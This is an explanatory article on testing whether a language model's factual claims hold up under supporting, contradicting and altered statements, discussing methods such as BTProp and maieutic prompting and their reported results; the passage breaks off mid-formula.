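# Testing a language model's factual claims with supporting, contradicting and altered statements

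## What a consistency test of a claim measures

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, read as well as its true ones. The usual way to catch a hallucination is to check it against a reliable source or an answer key. When neither is available, a tester can still ask the model any number of further questions on the same subject.

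A consistency test makes use of those further answers. The tester takes one factual statement from the model's output, the claim, and generates other statements that support it, follow from it or contradict it. The model then judges each of them, and the tester looks at whether its answers could all be right together. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compare this kind of check to cross-examination in court, where a witness earns credibility by holding up under repeated questioning. (Their own version leaves the claim alone and changes the irrelevant text in front of the question.)

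### The trouble with a single answer

The simplest check is to ask the model whether a statement is true or false. Researchers usually turn the reply into a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the model affirms the statement. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates the score from the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word, rescaled to add up to one. If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Other researchers ask the same question many times and take the share of "True" answers, or ask the model to state a probability.

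Such scores carry some information, but less than their size suggests. Hou and colleagues developed BTProp, a method that computes how probable a claim is from a whole tree of related statements. They first checked single scores on sentences from machine-written biographies. Of the true sentences, 65% scored 0.9 or higher, but so did 32% of the false ones. In a collection with equal numbers of true and false sentences, only about two-thirds of the sentences scoring 0.9 or higher would therefore be true. Some true sentences also received low scores, with 12% scoring below 0.2.

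A score can also be inconsistent with the model's other scores. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) give the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to the same claim not being supported. Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is supported and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it is not, spending $1.30 to collect $1. A calibration check can miss this because it averages over many cases. It tests whether about 70% of the statements that a model scores at 0.7 are true, but not whether the model's scores for a single claim are consistent with each other.

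Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, 160 texts with three possible labels each, exactly one of which applied. For every label they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the model's first-token probabilities favoured "no" both times. The two scores in a pair should sum to one, but they missed by 0.293 on average, and by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out, so part of a model's apparent inconsistency depends on how its scores are read. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that when "not" was added to a question, models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. However, Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's scores for a statement and its negation summed almost exactly to one.

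### Two claims and four relations

An example of a general, true claim is "Water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude". The US Department of Agriculture gives a boiling point of 212 °F at sea level and about 198 °F at 7,500 feet, and attributes the drop to lower air pressure. An example of a specific, false claim is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988", since it fell on 9 November 1989.

A test statement can relate to a claim in four useful ways. An equivalent statement is true exactly when the claim is. A supporting premise, in the strict sense, guarantees the claim if the premise is true. If the claim is true, any consequence of it must be true and any contradicting statement must be false.

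| Test statement | For the water claim | For the Wall claim | If it is true, the claim is | If it is false, the claim is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Water boils at a higher temperature at lower altitude. | The year in which the Berlin Wall fell was 1988. | true | false |
| Supporting premise (strict) | Water boils at a lower temperature under lower air pressure, and air pressure falls with altitude. | The Berlin Wall fell in November 1988. | true | open |
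| Consequence | Water boils at a lower temperature at 7,500 feet than at sea level. | The Berlin Wall fell in the 1980s. | open | false |
| Contradicting statement | Water boils at the same temperature at every altitude. | The Berlin Wall fell in 1987. | false | open |

The direction of the logical relation between a claim and a test statement matters. When the statement follows from the claim, the claim can be false even if the statement is true. For example, "The Berlin Wall fell in the 1980s" is true, but it follows from every wrong year from 1980 to 1988. If a statement that follows from the claim is false, however, the claim must be false too. "The Berlin Wall fell before 1989" follows from the same wrong years and is false. It is therefore a far better test than the statement about the decade, which would be true for almost any plausible error.

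A supporting premise, by contrast, proves the claim if it is true but does not disprove the claim if it is false. If the Wall had fallen in November 1988, the claim that it fell in 1988 would be true, but learning that it did not fall that month still leaves the other eleven months of 1988 possible.

Correctly rejecting a statement that contradicts a claim does not always establish the claim, because both can be false. For example, the claim "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" and the contradicting statement "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987" cannot both be true, but both are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contradiction* (2006) calls such statements contraries, and describes contradictories as pairs of which exactly one is true. Only the plain negation, "The Berlin Wall did not fall in 1988", is the claim's contradictory, so a correct "false" establishes the claim only when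 the model is judging the negation. The entry also retells Aristotle's example of "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well", which are both false if Socrates does not exist. Similarly, if a model has invented a person and given him a birth year, any other year is also false.

The position of the "not" also matters. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) uses the sentence "She didn't promise to help him", which "She promised to help him" contradicts. "She promised not to help him" is compatible with the original sentence but doesn't follow from it, since she may have promised nothing at all.

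With confidence scores in place of yes and no, the four relations become equations and inequalities. Write *s* for the score of a statement:

- equivalence: *s*(equivalence) = *s*(claim)
- supporting premise (strict): *s*(premise) ≤ *s*(claim)
- consequence: *s*(claim) ≤ *s*(consequence)
- contradicting statement: *s*(claim) + *s*(contradicting statement) ≤ 1, with a sum of exactly 1 if the contradicting statement is the plain negation

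A model that gives 0.6 to "fell in 1988" and 0.4 to "fell in the 1980s" is inconsistent, because the first claim implies the second and so can't be more probable. A model that gives 0.6 to 1988 and 0.6 to 1989 is also inconsistent, because only one of the dates can be right and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such constraints as structural, meaning that no single assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world could produce scores that violate them.

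### Natural language inference and the word "premise"

A consistency test requires deciding how each test statement relates to the claim. This is most often done by natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts, usually with a small trained model. The label is entailment if the second text must be true when the first is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing people a photo caption and asking for a second caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.

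An NLI label applies in only one direction, so Hou and colleagues run the model twice, once with each text first. If the claim entails the test statement but not the reverse, the statement is a consequence of the claim. If only the reverse holds, the statement is a strict supporting premise. If each entails the other, the two are equivalent. If the model labels either direction a contradiction, the statement counts as contradicting the claim. They discard statements that the model labels neutral in both directions.

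The word "premise" has two meanings here. In NLI, it means the first text of the pair, whatever it contains, and the second is the "hypothesis". Hou and colleagues, like other researchers who have a model argue about a claim, also use "premise" for any reason the model generates for or against the claim. Many such reasons are supporting premises only in a loose sense, because they make the claim more likely without guaranteeing that it is true. "Air pressure falls with altitude" is a good reason to accept the water claim, but it implies the claim only when combined with the fact that water boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure. Wu and colleagues define entailment strictly, requiring the second statement to be true in every possible world in which the first is true, and they show how much this can depend on facts that neither sentence mentions. For example, "Paris is in a European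 country" entails "France is a European country" only if we already accept that Paris is in France.

NLI labels reflect what a typical reader would conclude, which is a weaker standard than truth in every possible world. Readers differ. When Bowman and colleagues had five people label about a tenth of their pairs, all five agreed on 58% of those pairs. For some pairs, the right label depends on what the reader assumes. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. The two dates for the fall of the Berlin Wall don't have this problem because readers take the fall to be a single event.

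### Inconsistency, consistency and truth

The table of relations shows what follows if a test statement is true or false. A tester without an answer key does not know which it is and has only the model's answers, any of which may be wrong. Suppose a model affirms that the Wall fell in 1988 and denies that it fell before 1989. The tester can tell without an outside source that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. Here the claim is wrong. If a model affirmed the water claim but denied that water boils at a lower temperature at 7,500 feet than at sea level, the claim would be right and the second answer wrong. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination, defines logical inconsistency as contradiction within a response, regardless of its factual accuracy.

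Consistency does not prove truth either. A model that has the wrong year for the fall of the Berlin Wall can affirm 1988, affirm the 1980s, deny 1987 and deny 1989. These four answers are consistent, but two of them are wrong. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that existing detection methods mostly detect consistency, not correctness. In one example, they shuffled the options of a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman whose doctors test her for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B switched between answers as the order changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model with further training, always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark counts both models as wrong, but only the first model's error shows up as inconsistency. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that stable errors do not become rarer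 as models get larger.

Using a consistency test to judge truth relies on the hope that the model's errors are scattered. Hou and colleagues explicitly assume that mistaken scores are sporadic, so that many related statements together can outweigh them. In their example, an imagined model gives a score of only 0.1 to a true statement about what determines a star's temperature, but gives a high score to a consequence of that statement and a low score to a statement that contradicts it. They call this combination logically inconsistent and correct it by raising the true statement's score.

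A model can consistently reject a claim while accepting one of its consequences and rejecting one of its rivals, because a false claim can have a true consequence and a false rival. For example, the claim that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988 is false, but the Wall did fall in the 1980s and did not fall in 1987. A model's correct answers about the 1980s and 1987 are therefore only evidence for the 1988 claim, and such evidence can be quite weak. BTProp assumes that a consequence of a false claim is true half the time, so a consequence known to be true doubles the odds on the claim. Doubling is much too large an increase when the consequence is that the Wall fell in the 1980s.

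### Measuring a model and judging a claim

Researchers use consistency tests for two purposes, which require different evidence. One is to measure how consistent a model is, which requires only the model's answers. Li and colleagues did this without using correct labels when they tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its scores for a label and the label's negation differed from one by 0.064 on average. They asked every question twice and found that this difference was about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce.

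The other use of a consistency test is to guess whether a particular claim is true. This requires evidence that inconsistent answers and false claims tend to occur together, which has to come from a collection of claims already labeled true or false. Evaluating a detector therefore takes labels, even if applying it doesn't. BTProp needs some labels even before it is applied, because Hou and colleagues used 120 examples from the biography collection to estimate how reliable the model's scores are.

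In tests by Wu and colleagues, the stability of an answer under changes of context was a good guide to correctness on arithmetic word problems but a poor one on high-school statistics questions. Averaged over 16 models, its AUROC was 91.7% on the word problems and 59.7% on the statistics questions. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

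AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. When the goal is to catch false claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. The curve shows how precision changes as the detector flags more claims. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR depends heavily on how common false claims are. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models mostly got wrong, Wu and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. Those ratings had an AUROC of 49.0%, no better than chance, but their AUC-PR was 84.6% for finding wrong answers and 15.1% for finding right ones.

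F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* at one fixed cut-off, as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). It also makes a detector look better than it is when many of the claims are false. If three quarters of the claims are false, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. The choice of cut-off can inflate F1 further. For each method they compared, Hou and colleagues picked the cut-off that gave the highest F1, which a user with no labelled claims could not do.

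## Preparing a claim and choosing how to test it

A tester needs a clear claim before generating any test statements. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" is ready to use, but many sentences in a model's output contain pronouns, mix facts with opinions or state several facts at once. The tester has to turn such a sentence into one or more clear claims, then decide what kind of test statement suits each.

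### Making the sentence stand alone

In the BTProp experiments, the second sentence of a machine-written biography of John Russell Reynolds begins "He was born in London, the son of a barrister". A model can't assess this sentence on its own because "he" could be anyone. Hou and colleagues therefore give GPT-3.5 the whole paragraph and ask it to replace the sentence's pronouns and partial names with full names, without changing the meaning or adding information. Researchers call this step decontextualization.

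Some sentences need more than a name to be clear on their own. *DnDScore* (2024) lists four kinds of edit from earlier work: completing names and replacing pronouns, removing linking words, adding a phrase that gives the wider setting, and adding background information. *Molecular Facts* (2024) recommends adding as little information as possible while ensuring that the claim has only one interpretation when read alone. Extra information matters in a consistency test because each added detail could itself be wrong.

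It is hard to tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supported government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but it omits that he was talking about electric vehicles. If he opposes regulation in healthcare, a fact-checker who found this out would wrongly mark the claim as false. A claim can also look incomplete when it has enough context. The claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but a reader can identify it because only one court fits the description.

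Metropolitansky and Larson conclude that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. They look up evidence for the extracted claim and for a version with as much context as possible, then compare the results. Even with the best of four extraction programs, about a fifth of the claims either got a different verdict than the fuller version did or were judged on evidence that did not support the fuller version. A tester without access to evidence could ask the model about both versions and see whether its answer changes.

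### Dropping what nobody can check

Model output also contains sentences that are neither true nor false. Annotators had labelled lines such as "Sure!" as "true", so Hou and colleagues removed them by hand to keep them out of the results. Their splitting prompt, which asks a model to list the factual claims in a sentence, returns no claims for "I think pizza is the best food ever!" A second version of the prompt also excludes hypotheticals, such as the assumption that there is a highest prime number.

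*Factcheck-Bench* (2023), whose annotated answers supply one of the BTProp test sets, has similar rules. Its annotators skip opinions, obvious facts such as the sun rising in the east, and personal experiences with no public information about them. Of these, only the obvious facts could be checked, and leaving them out just saves effort.

A program that extracts claims needs explicit instructions for handling content that can't be checked. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, and 63% of the sentences in their final sample contained a factual claim. DnD, an extraction program without instructions for sentences that contain no factual claim, extracted claims from 97% of those sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, removes only the uncheckable part when a sentence mixes checkable and uncheckable content. For example,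 a good extraction from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" keeps the numbers of stars and stripes and drops "iconic".

Claimify also rejects sentences that remain ambiguous in context. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, the people, the policy and the year are all unclear. If most readers would interpret the sentence the same way after reading the surrounding text, Claimify writes that interpretation into the sentence. Otherwise, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

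### Splitting a sentence with several facts

Hou and colleagues show the model how to split a sentence into separate claims, using the example "The world's largest desert is Antarctica, and it is larger than the Sahara." The two claims are that Antarctica is the world's largest desert and that Antarctica is larger than the Sahara. The original sentence is true only if every claim in it is true.

A model that judges a sentence as a whole can miss a false part. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes how models tend to check the most noticeable condition in a claim and neglect the others. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system accepted statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts. Judging each part separately also shows where an error lies. For example, *CoVer* (2026) discusses claims that attribute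 something correctly but give a false cause for it.

Splitting introduces errors, though they are usually small. In the comparison by Metropolitansky and Larson, between 89.1% and 99.2% of the extracted claims followed from the original text, depending on the program. *VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 split passages from answers to veterinary questions. Eleven had problems, including five slight changes of meaning, but correcting the splits barely changed the final scores. Still, *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can lead to a wrong verdict on the claim even when the model judges every part correctly.

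Splitting a claim into smaller ones also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, then note that someone could go on to extract "California exists".

Studies of fact-checking against documents have found mixed benefits:

- In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on smaller specialised models and multiplied the cost by two to four.
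- *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the effect of splitting depends on which model does the checking.
- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports a gain of 0.06 in F1 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating the evidence for the whole claim brought almost no gain there, and F1 fell by 0.07 on another dataset.

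A consistency test uses no documents, so the closest substitute for separate evidence on each part of a claim is a separate set of test statements. One BTProp example shows why these are needed. GPT-3.5 gave a high confidence score to a false sentence about Adiele Afigbo and to each of the three claims BTProp split it into. The error showed only when BTProp generated other dates of death for one of those claims and GPT-3.5 affirmed them too.

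### Making a vague claim specific

A claim can stand alone, state a single fact and still be too vague to test. Hou and colleagues report such a failure with the claim that Linux adoption has been limited compared to Windows and macOS. BTProp generated two reasonable premises, and the model rated both true with high confidence. Because the premises supported the view that Linux is widely used, BTProp counted them as contradicting the claim and lowered its probability.

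Hou and colleagues suspect that the claim has no definite correct label, because it could be about personal computers or cloud computing. If so, generating more test statements would not have helped, because some would support the claim on one reading, others would contradict it on the other, and the final probability would depend on which kind the model happened to produce.

The tester has to choose a reading before generating any statements. "Fewer personal computers run Linux than run Windows or macOS" and "Fewer cloud servers run Linux than run Windows" are separate claims, and one can be true while the other is false. A premise about servers has no bearing on the claim about personal computers, so an NLI model should label it neutral and BTProp would discard it. If the original text doesn't show which reading the writer meant, the tester can set the claim aside, as Claimify does, or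 test both readings and report each result.

Ordinary preparation would not have caught this, because the rewriting prompt in BTProp forbids adding information and people had already edited the claims in this dataset to contain only one fact each. Even specialists can find such claims difficult. In an example from *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a social media user wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some annotators took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others thought it meant skipping menstruation.

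### The two selection prompts

BTProp always tries to split a claim first. If the claim doesn't split, the model itself selects the kind of test statement: logical premises, which support or contradict the claim by reasoning; altered statements, which change one of its details; or both. Hou and colleagues wrote one selection prompt for GPT-3.5 and another for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller open-weight model.

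Both prompts contain the same five worked examples. The model should choose logical premises for "Eating a balanced diet improves overall health" and for a forecast that artificial intelligence will replace most jobs. It should choose altered statements for claims about who wrote *War and Peace* and how tall Mount Everest is. It should choose both for "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level".

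The instructions differ more between the two versions than the examples do. In the GPT-3.5 version, Hou and colleagues tell the model to prefer logical premises whenever they are easy to find, and to consider altered statements if the claim contains names, numbers, dates or other conditions that can vary. In the Llama version, they state no such preference. They recommend logical premises for abstract or general claims and for claims with complex or conditional relationships, and altered statements for claims with specific details such as dates, places, names and numbers.

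These categories overlap. Another example in the Llama prompt claims that a bridge will hold 75 cars at once if the cars are light. The claim is conditional, which calls for logical premises, but it also contains a number. The prompt gives altered statements alone as the answer, although "both" would fit the instructions at least as well.

The basic rule makes sense because not every claim has a single detail to replace. The claim about a balanced diet doesn't, since changing "health" to "eyesight" produces a different claim that could be true alongside the original. But a balanced diet might improve health for many reasons, and a model can judge each of them separately.

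The situation is reversed for a bare fact such as a birth date, where most premises are either too weak or nearly identical to the claim. "He was at school in the 1830s" fits many birth dates, while "He turned 30 on 22 May 1858" just restates one. But changing the date always produces a contradicting statement, since a person has only one date of birth. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that models have relatively high error rates for names and other specific details, and especially for numbers and dates.

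A tester can use both approaches on the claim about boiling water, by changing the stated temperature and by asking about the physics that explains it. Everest's height is a measurement with no comparable explanation, which may be why the prompts recommend only altered statements for it.

### Testing the strategies separately

Hou and colleagues measured how well BTProp works with only one kind of test statement. They used GPT-3.5 and FELM-Science, a set of labelled passages from model answers about science.

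| Test statements | AUROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| All strategies | 79.1% | 52.3% |
| Altered statements only | 77.4% | 47.5% |
| None (one direct question) | 75.5% | 37.2% |
| Logical premises only | 70.2% | 30.7% |
| Splitting only | 67.9% | 31.2% |

Altered statements alone provided about half of the total gain in AUROC over a direct question, and about two-thirds of the gain in AUC-PR. Logical premises alone did worse than asking the model whether the claim was true. This result fits poorly with Hou and colleagues' instruction to the same model to prefer logical premises. On these figures, a tester would do better to begin with altered statements and add premises where the claim has no suitable detail to change.

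The poor result with premises has several possible causes. This version of BTProp used premises for every claim, including claims about bare facts for which few informative premises exist. Its prompts have the model judge the claim and then give reasons for that judgement, so a wrong judgement can lead to wrong premises. BTProp also groups confidence scores into five bands, so it treats 0.91 and 0.99 as the same, whereas asking the model directly preserves the difference. That loss of detail could also help explain why splitting did so badly, since a claim that does not split has no test statements to compensate for it.

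The advantage of altered statements may come partly from how BTProp handles them. It assumes that the model believes these statements, because they come from the model's own answers, instead of having the model score them. It also uses separately tuned settings for how reliable they are.

The experiment gives only limited support to the selection rule. It covers one dataset and one model that is now old, and Hou and colleagues report no margins of error. They also did not compare the model's choices with random choices or with using both kinds of statement every time. The combination may have scored 1.7 points more than altered statements alone because the model chose well, or because BTProp used more varied statements.

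### Later evidence on the choice

Later studies mostly compare alterations with each other rather than with premises. Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tests claims with four kinds of altered statement and removes one kind at a time. Removing changes to names and other attributes reduced F1 from 0.816 to 0.774. Removing changes to dates reduced it to 0.798, as did removing changes to logical relations, and removing changes to numbers reduced it to 0.804. Feng reports the starting figure of 0.816 for just 100 question-answer pairs, so the smaller differences could come from a handful of answers. The method failed mainly on specialised subjects, statements with several interrelated claims and subjective content, which is a further reason to prepare claims first.

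*PARALLAX* (2026) also found a benefit from varied alterations. It trains a small classifier on how corrupting a response changes a model's internal activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the classifier scored 0.710 with four kinds of corruption together and between 0.651 and 0.672 with each kind alone. This supports mixing alterations, but the classifier uses the model's internal activations, whereas BTProp relies on the model's answers.

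A tester could also skip the selection step. MetaQA, the method presented in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025), always generates both reworded and negated copies of an answer. It did particularly well on TruthfulQA's questions about law and its "confusion" category, and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because such questions ask only for facts. That would fit the rule for bare facts, but their experiment did not include premises.

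A tester can also choose a test based on the model's response instead of the claim's wording. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, measure how certain a model is of its verdict and whether its reasons change when it assumes that the claim is true or false. They accept a certain and consistent verdict without further checks. Otherwise they search for evidence, most thoroughly when the verdict is both uncertain and inconsistent. With GPT-4o, their system reached an F1 of 0.76 on the false claims in HoVER, a set of claims that require several steps of reasoning, while the best of four other fact-checking systems reached 0.68. Their system chooses between searches, so these results do not show when to use premises or altered statements. But a tester could similarly use more test statements on claims about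 which the model seems unsure.

### Choices for eight kinds of claim

The table below applies the rule to eight kinds of claim. Choices marked "Inference" follow from the reasoning above, but no cited source makes them for that kind of claim.

| Kind | Claim | Choice | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Smoking causes lung cancer. | Logical premises | The model can judge the mechanism and the medical evidence separately. | Inference |
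| Definitional | A square is a rectangle whose sides are all equal. | Consequences | A definition implies further facts, such as "Every square has four right angles". | Inference |
| Numeric | Mount Everest is 8,848 metres tall. | Altered statements | Any clearly different height contradicts the claim. | Hou and colleagues |
| Superlative | The world's largest desert is Antarctica. | Both | Naming another desert contradicts the claim, and Antarctica must also be larger than the Sahara. | Inference |
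| Negative | The Berlin Wall did not fall in 1988. | Remove "not", then choose | Changing the year does not contradict the claim. | Inference |
| Several facts | John Russell Reynolds was born in London and studied at Trinity College, Cambridge. | Split, then altered statements | Each part has its own place name to change. | Hou and colleagues |
| Time-dependent | Angela Merkel is the chancellor of Germany. | Add a date, then altered statements | The claim was true in 2015 and false in 2022. | Inference |
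| Opinion | Pizza is the best food ever. | No test | No fact would settle it. | Hou and colleagues |

The change to a numeric claim has to be larger than rounding could explain. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) lists rounding as a source of disagreement, for example when a document gives 1,001 and a claim gives 1,000. If a model accepts both 8,848 and 8,849 metres as the height of Everest, rounding may explain it, but accepting both 8,848 and 8,348 would be inconsistent.

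Negative claims are easy to test badly because an altered version can be compatible with the original. For example, "The Berlin Wall did not fall in 1987" and "The Berlin Wall did not fall in 1988" are both true. Removing "not" from the second claim gives its contradictory, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988", so the tester can choose test statements for that and then reverse the result. Treating a general negative claim the same way, such as "Eating carrots does not improve night vision", would lead to logical premises.

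If a time-dependent claim has no date, an outdated answer can look like an error because the model may have learned about a different period from the one the writer meant. Models also might not have seen newer information, so Yang and colleagues used only questions dated before 2023 from FreshQA, a dataset about changing facts.

Causal claims may need more test statements than numeric ones. *LongNovel* (2026) had models compare summaries of novels with the original text. GPT-5.2-chat detected up to 82.8% of wrong numbers but only 36.3% of errors in the order of events, and errors about causes were also among the hardest to find. Feng alters a causal claim by swapping cause and effect, turning "Rain causes wet streets" into "Wet streets cause rain". The swapped statement is a useful addition to premises, but a model can reject it just because it sounds absurd, even if the model can't determine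 whether the original is true.

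## Asking a model for reasons for and against a claim

The claim that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude contains no name, date, number or place to change, so a tester has to use reasons instead, meaning facts that would explain why the claim is true or why it is false. The model under test usually supplies these reasons itself. The tester can let it choose one side to defend, make it defend both, or compare the two defences.

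### Judging the claim first

BTProp uses two prompts, written by Hou and colleagues, to get premises for or against a claim. The first asks the model whether the claim is true or false and, if it is true, requests several supporting premises. If the model answers "true", BTProp keeps those premises and never asks for any against the claim. If the model answers "false", the second prompt repeats the question and requests contradictory premises.

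For the water claim, a run could go like this:

1. The model reads the claim and answers "True".
2. It gives two premises, "Air pressure falls as altitude increases" and "Water boils at a lower temperature under lower air pressure".
3. An NLI model compares each premise with the claim, and BTProp discards any that come out neutral.
4. The model scores each remaining premise in reply to a separate "True or False?" prompt.
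5. BTProp treats each premise as a new claim and generates test statements for it, until the tree is two levels deep.

If the model had answered "False" first, it might have given "Water boils at 100 °C at every altitude" as its reason and left out air pressure.

The premises may only repeat the model's first judgement. One worked example in the prompts is the popular but false claim that eating carrots improves night vision. A model that accepts this claim could support it with "Carrots are rich in vitamin A" and "Vitamin A is necessary for healthy vision". Both premises are true and would probably get high scores, which would make the wrong judgement look better founded than it is.

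With its published settings, BTProp gives a claim a probability of 67% if the claim scores 0.9 or higher and has no test statements. Two premises that also score 0.9 or higher, and that the NLI model classifies as entailing the claim, raise this to 82%. The calculation treats the premises as separate evidence, although the same mistake could have produced all three high scores.

Asking for a judgement again can still help, because the model sometimes gives a different one. In an example from Hou and colleagues, a model wrongly accepts a statement about the freezing point of water on Mount Everest. When BTProp asks for premises, the model reverses its initial judgement and argues against the statement, on the grounds that low pressure has little effect on freezing. It also scores these premises highly, so BTProp lowers the probability of the original statement.

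The model can also give inconsistent answers to the two premise prompts. If it answers "false" to the first and "true" to the second, it supplies no premises. One line of the second prompt mistakenly tells the model to output "True" when the statement is false, although the worked examples show the intended format. Hou and colleagues say that better prompts may exist and leave finding them to future work.

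### Explaining both answers

In maieutic prompting, the model has to give reasons both for and against a claim, instead of choosing a side. The method is named after Socrates' practice of questioning people until the contradictions in their beliefs came out. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) write the claim as a question and have the model complete the sentence that follows, once starting with "True, because" and once with "False, because".

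They give two arguments for fixing the answer in advance. It makes the model produce explanations it would not otherwise have produced, and it makes them more specific. Without a fixed answer, a model tends to write a bland explanation that fits either answer.

The water claim would go through these steps:

1. After "True, because", the model writes "air pressure falls with altitude".
2. After "False, because", it writes "water always boils at 100 °C".
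3. The tester asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the questioning of that explanation ends there.
4. If the model accepts both or rejects both, the tester questions the explanation in the same way as the claim: "Water always boils at 100 °C? True, because" and then "False, because".
5. The tester removes any branch that still ends in an explanation on which the model's answers conflict.
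6. A solver then looks for the set of true and false labels that fits best with the remaining answers.

At least one of the two explanations must support a wrong answer, so the method produces bad reasons by design and relies on the model to recognise them when asked about them directly. This is plausible for "water always boils at 100 °C", which is a simpler statement than the original claim, but less so for a misconception that the model learned along with its usual justification.

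Jung and colleagues read GPT-3's explanations for 100 common-sense questions and found many faults, which gave them good reason not to trust explanations without checking them. Sometimes the explanation did not lead to the answer that followed it, and sometimes the model called its own explanation false when they asked about it separately.

The researchers also tested variations of the method with GPT-3 on Com2Sense, a set of common-sense statements, to see which parts mattered. The full method judged 72.5% of the statements correctly. When the model had to write its explanations without a fixed answer, accuracy fell to 68.4%, a difference of about 16 of the 402 statements tested.

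This comparison favours asking for both sides, but it does not test BTProp's prompts. BTProp has the model answer before explaining, the reverse of the order in the 68.4% version. None of these studies compares BTProp's order with a request for both sides while keeping everything else the same.

### How many reasons to ask for

Jung and colleagues also varied the size of the tree. Depth is the number of rounds of questioning, and width is the number of explanations they sample for each answer in the first round. The figures are accuracies on the same 402 statements.

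| Rounds or explanations | Accuracy at this depth | Accuracy at this width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| 5 | not reported | 71.5% |
| 10 | not reported | 72.1% |

A second round of questioning added 11 points and a third added nothing. Asking for three explanations per answer instead of one added 10 points, but asking for ten did no better than three. Jung and colleagues attribute the lack of gain from a third round to topic drift. For example, an explanation of why air pressure falls with altitude might concern gravity, and an explanation of the point about gravity might have nothing to do with boiling. They attribute the lack of gain beyond three explanations to increasing repetition of earlier ones.

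The explanations also have to differ from each other. Jung and colleagues normally sample explanations at random in the first round and take the most likely wording in the second. When they took the most likely wording in both rounds, accuracy fell to 67.2%, while sampling at random in both gave 72.0%.

Jung and colleagues' best setting uses three explanations for each answer and two rounds. It produces at most 18 explanations, with six in the first round and up to two more for each of those in the second. That is a reasonable starting point, but the exact numbers deserve little weight because the settings were chosen using the same 402 statements, a one-point difference is only four statements, and GPT-3 is far weaker than current models.

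In a separate check, six specialists in language processing reviewed 100 questions, half of which the method had answered wrongly, and rated the explanations it had accepted as true. For the wrongly answered questions, they rated 42% of the accepted sets of explanations as entirely factual and 23% as fully helpful for reaching the correct answer. Many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, which is another reason to make a claim specific before testing it.

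### Comparing the reasons with each other

Wang and colleagues have the model explain its judgment of a claim several times assuming the claim is true, and equally often assuming it is false. They then measure how much the two groups of explanations contradict each other. They argue that if the model has learned whether the claim is true, the assumption should make little difference to its explanations.

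Write *a*₁ to *a*ₖ for the *K* explanations that assume the claim is true and *b*₁ to *b*ₖ for the *K* that assume it is false. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be the probability, according to an NLI model, that *x* and *y* contradict each other when *x* comes first. The consistency of the reasoning is then:

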